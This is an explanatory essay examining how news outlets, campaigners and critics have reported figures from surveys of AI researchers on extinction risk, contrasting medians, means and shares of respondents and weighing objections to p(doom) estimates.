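Early coverage of the 2023 survey used the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from January 2024, describes that month's headlines as variations on the claim that there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. That phrasing makes the figure sound like a joint forecast by the whole field. Scientific American more carefully reported that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, which correctly describes a median and shows readers that many respondents went higher.

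Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, wrongly gave 5% as the "mean prediction" on both the general question and the 100-year question. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, so a reader who wanted a mean for an expected-loss calculation would have used about a third of the correct figure.

The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reports that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or another extremely bad outcome. That was the share only among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and they gave a chance of 5% *or more*. Among all respondents, the share was 58%. The figures are easy to confuse because 48% was also the share of all respondents who gave 10% or more in 2022.

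Readers also have to decide whether 5% is a lot. Katja Grace called the figure "totally bad news" when IT Brew (2024) asked whether it was good or bad. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* repeats a comment made to New Scientist that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more telling than the exact percentage. On that view, the choice between median and mean matters much less, since both are far from minuscule.

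### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known use of a share of researchers comes from a talk about AI that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, gave in early 2023 to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The first takeaway listed for the podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), is that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct because they cannot control AI. In a transcript on The Singju Post, the speakers compare this to boarding a plane when half of its engineers say there is a 10% chance that "everybody goes down".

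On 24 March 2023, the day the podcast came out, the New York Times ran *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari that opened with the plane comparison. They described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, and wrote that half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems.

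The 50% comes from the loss-of-control question in the 2022 ESPAI. Sundin reports in the 2023 fact-check *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 162 people answered that question and 81 of them gave 10% or more. The "over 700" is the number of people who took any part in the survey. They did not all work for the leading companies, since AI Impacts had invited people who published at two conferences, wherever they worked.

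The podcast page's version of the claim also left out the question's mention of disempowerment, while the essay's version left out the loss of control instead. That omission makes the essay's wording closer to the general question, for which the median answer from 149 people was 5%.

Critics responded within weeks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the claim rested on 81 people. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted Mitchell's count and called the claim false. Weiss-Blatt wanted corrections from the New York Times and from Time, where the physicist Max Tegmark had made much the same claim. Sundin added that only 4% of the people invited had answered the question (162 of 4,271).

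The critics were right about the 700 and that two conferences are not the whole field, but the 4% is misleading. AI Impacts chose at random which respondents would see each question, and says that in 2023 an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. So the count was low because few respondents were shown the question. The relevant response rate is the survey's overall 17%. A random sample of 162 people that splits evenly has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true share among all respondents was probably between 42% and 58%.

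Larger samples gave similar results, so "about half" was not an accident of a small sample. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question, and 51.4% of them, or about 340, gave a probability of 10% or more. Even in 2022, Harris and Raskin could have cited the five-outcome question, on which 48% of 559 respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance.

The 51% figure was, however, the highest available. The 2023 shares on the other three questions were 47%, 41% and 38%, and the abstract of the journal article by Grace and colleagues gives the range, 38% to 51%. Sundin complained that the campaigners had picked the question with twice the risk. The risk was twice as high by the 2022 medians, 10% and 5%, but less than a third higher by the means, 20.5% and 15.7%, so the choice looks less selective when the critic uses means.

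The plane analogy is harder to defend. It suggests engineers reporting on a machine they have built, with the danger confined to one flight, whereas the respondents were guessing about the danger from future systems over an unlimited period. Sundin compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a reason to give the answers less weight as evidence about the risk, but it doesn't affect whether half of the respondents gave them.

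The claim still appears with the older data. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the 48% figure from 2022 and describes its source as a survey of 738 people. Only 559 of them answered the question behind that figure, and the share had fallen to 38% by 2023.

### Small changes of wording

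Even Grace and colleagues misdescribed these shares. They wrote in their preprint that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents estimated "a greater than 10% chance", but they labelled the accompanying chart as 10% or higher. Only the label can be right, because the 51.4% comes from the loss-of-control question, which had a median answer of exactly 10%. At most half of the answers could be higher than that, so the 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%. The journal abstract uses "at least", but Felton had already quoted the preprint's wording.

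Another error is to combine two statistics, as in "48% of researchers gave a median 10% chance". A median summarises a group of answers, so no individual can give one. The correct wording for the 2022 figure is "48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance".

The verb "believe" can also mislead. Sundin put the claim under the subheading "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", which neither Harris nor Raskin had said. A researcher who answers 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't happen. Campaigners benefit when audiences miss this, but here a critic overstated the claim, which made it easier to dismiss.

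### Campaigns and the mean

In the clearest example of a campaign citing the mean, PauseAI also gives the medians. The group, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, labels the entry for machine-learning researchers in its *List of p(doom) values* "Mean in 2023". It adds in a note that the value depends on the question and that the medians were 5–10%. Campaigners could make the risk look larger by citing the mean without mentioning the skew.

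The list's weakness is in its comparisons. It seems to run from the highest risk to the lowest, and it mixes researchers' means with individuals' guesses and with dangers such as Russian roulette and weekly BASE jumping. It gives a mean for the machine-learning researchers but a median, 3%, for domain experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. If it had used the researchers' median of 5%, they would probably have ranked below some of the individuals they now rank above. A careful reader can work this out from the note, but most people will look at the order.

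Sceptics can exploit the mean as well. Sundin offered the alternative headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise" for the 2022 survey to show how easy it is to pick a flattering number. The 50% is apparently the sum of the means for the two good categories. Adding them is legitimate, but "paradise" is a joke, since more than half of the 50% was for outcomes that were only good on balance.

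Reporting the figures properly takes very little space. Directly after quoting the question, the Harvard audience study *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the median of 5%, the mean of 16.2% and the number of respondents, 1,321, in one sentence. Readers can see the skew from the two averages, and they can't mistake the survey's 2,778 participants for the number who answered this question. Soares is one of the study's two authors and also belongs to the team behind the book's website, which gives only "48 percent".

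### Objections to every figure

Some critics, including several interviewed by Scientific American, think that no summary of these answers is worth quoting. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that for some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

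Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the five-outcome question. The three direct extinction questions don't include that assumption, and their means were higher, so the assumption can't explain the results by itself. Van Erven's objection is stronger, because two researchers who both answer 5% may have entirely different events in mind, and readers can't tell that from the median or the mean.

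Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues for leaving out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Other critics suspected that funding from effective altruism, a movement that prioritises AI risk, had influenced the questions. AI Impacts replies that it has found funding easy to get for this kind of work, so it has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to respondents. This answers the charge of chasing grants but doesn't address the omitted conferences, where researchers might have answered differently.

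A more basic objection is that nobody has the knowledge needed to produce such a probability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of safety data, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to use as a baseline. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. On this view, pooling the estimates only turns many baseless numbers "into a single baseless number".

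If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the arguments for preferring the mean or the geometric mean of odds as an estimate of risk fail. The median would still describe opinion, as would the share of researchers who answered 10% or more. The objection also applies to low estimates. Someone who answers zero has no better basis for the number than someone who answers 20%, so a lack of evidence doesn't by itself make the risk small.

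Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts often forecast poorly and that their own respondents show signs of doing so. Shendruk quotes this passage against them. But in the same discussion they argue that "educated guesses are what we must all rely on", and that researchers who know the technology are among the people best placed to make them.

In the survey's FAQ, AI Impacts gives two further reasons for asking researchers to estimate the risk. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and even unreliable guesses are enough to disprove that. Policy also depends on guesses, whether or not anyone writes them down, because a government that rushes or regulates a technology is betting on how harmful it will be.

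The first reason is persuasive, but it depends only on the distribution of answers and doesn't support any pooled probability. The second shows that guesses are unavoidable, but not that averaging researchers' guesses gives a good one. In practice the two sides differ less than they seem to. The FAQ recommends more dedicated analysis over acting on the exact numbers, and Dietterich wants funding for careful assessments of each risk and benefit.

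### Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe hide the uncertainty and diversity of scientific opinion. They instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers which one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3% gave priority to existential risk.

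According to an account of the same survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, the team read and coded 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk was at 3.4%, and the category of alignment and control was at 4.0%. An answer could apparently fall into more than one category, so between 4% and 7.4% of answers mentioned at least one of these two.

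These results help correct the idea that extinction dominates researchers' thinking. They don't contradict the median of 5%, because a question about the greatest worry measures what comes to mind first, not probability. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The title of the UCL account contains the question of whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and the answer "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data allow.

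The ESPAI contains evidence that researchers can be concerned about both extinction and misinformation. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for extinction risk was 5%. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, ahead of more exotic dangers, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

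AI Impacts points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 ESPAI. A low response rate doesn't show which way either survey's results lean, but dismissing one survey for its low rate while accepting the other would be inconsistent.

### From surveys to named individuals

The extinction estimate that drew the most attention in September 2026 came from one person. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

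Reporters explained Hubinger's number by setting it beside estimates from other well-known people. The specific estimates in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* come from Hubinger, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, says the odds depend on whom you ask, links to PauseAI's list, and gives figures from individuals, including 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Journalists had no recent ESPAI figure to use instead, because the latest published answers were almost three years old.

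In the 2023 version of the plane analogy, half of the engineers had doubts about the plane. Axios later asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. According to the article, people inside AI companies may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside hear a safety warning.

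When writers quote individual researchers, their choice of whom to quote can change the picture far more than the choice between a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. All the researchers quoted on the If Anyone Builds It page signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so their estimates can't represent the field. The page also has a footnote criticising the trading of p(doom) numbers, because one number hides whether a person thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or could but won't. According to the footnote, even 5% should cause extreme alarm.

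One person can also give more than one estimate. The If Anyone Builds It page quotes Hinton in 2024 putting the risk at more than 50%, while Scribner gives his estimate as 10–20%. The higher figure was his own impression, and the lower one allowed for other people's views, an informal kind of pooling. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

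It is also easy to misreport dates. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then restates it as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The end of the current decade was the date given by Coxon, whose post attached no probability to it.

An insider such as Hubinger may know things about unreleased systems that most conference authors don't, which is a reason to listen, although outsiders can't check how that knowledge led to the number. The ESPAI can't show how unusual the estimate is, because none of its extinction questions asked about ten years. In 2023, 41% of respondents to the 100-year question gave 10% or more, but a 10% risk within ten years is a much stronger claim.
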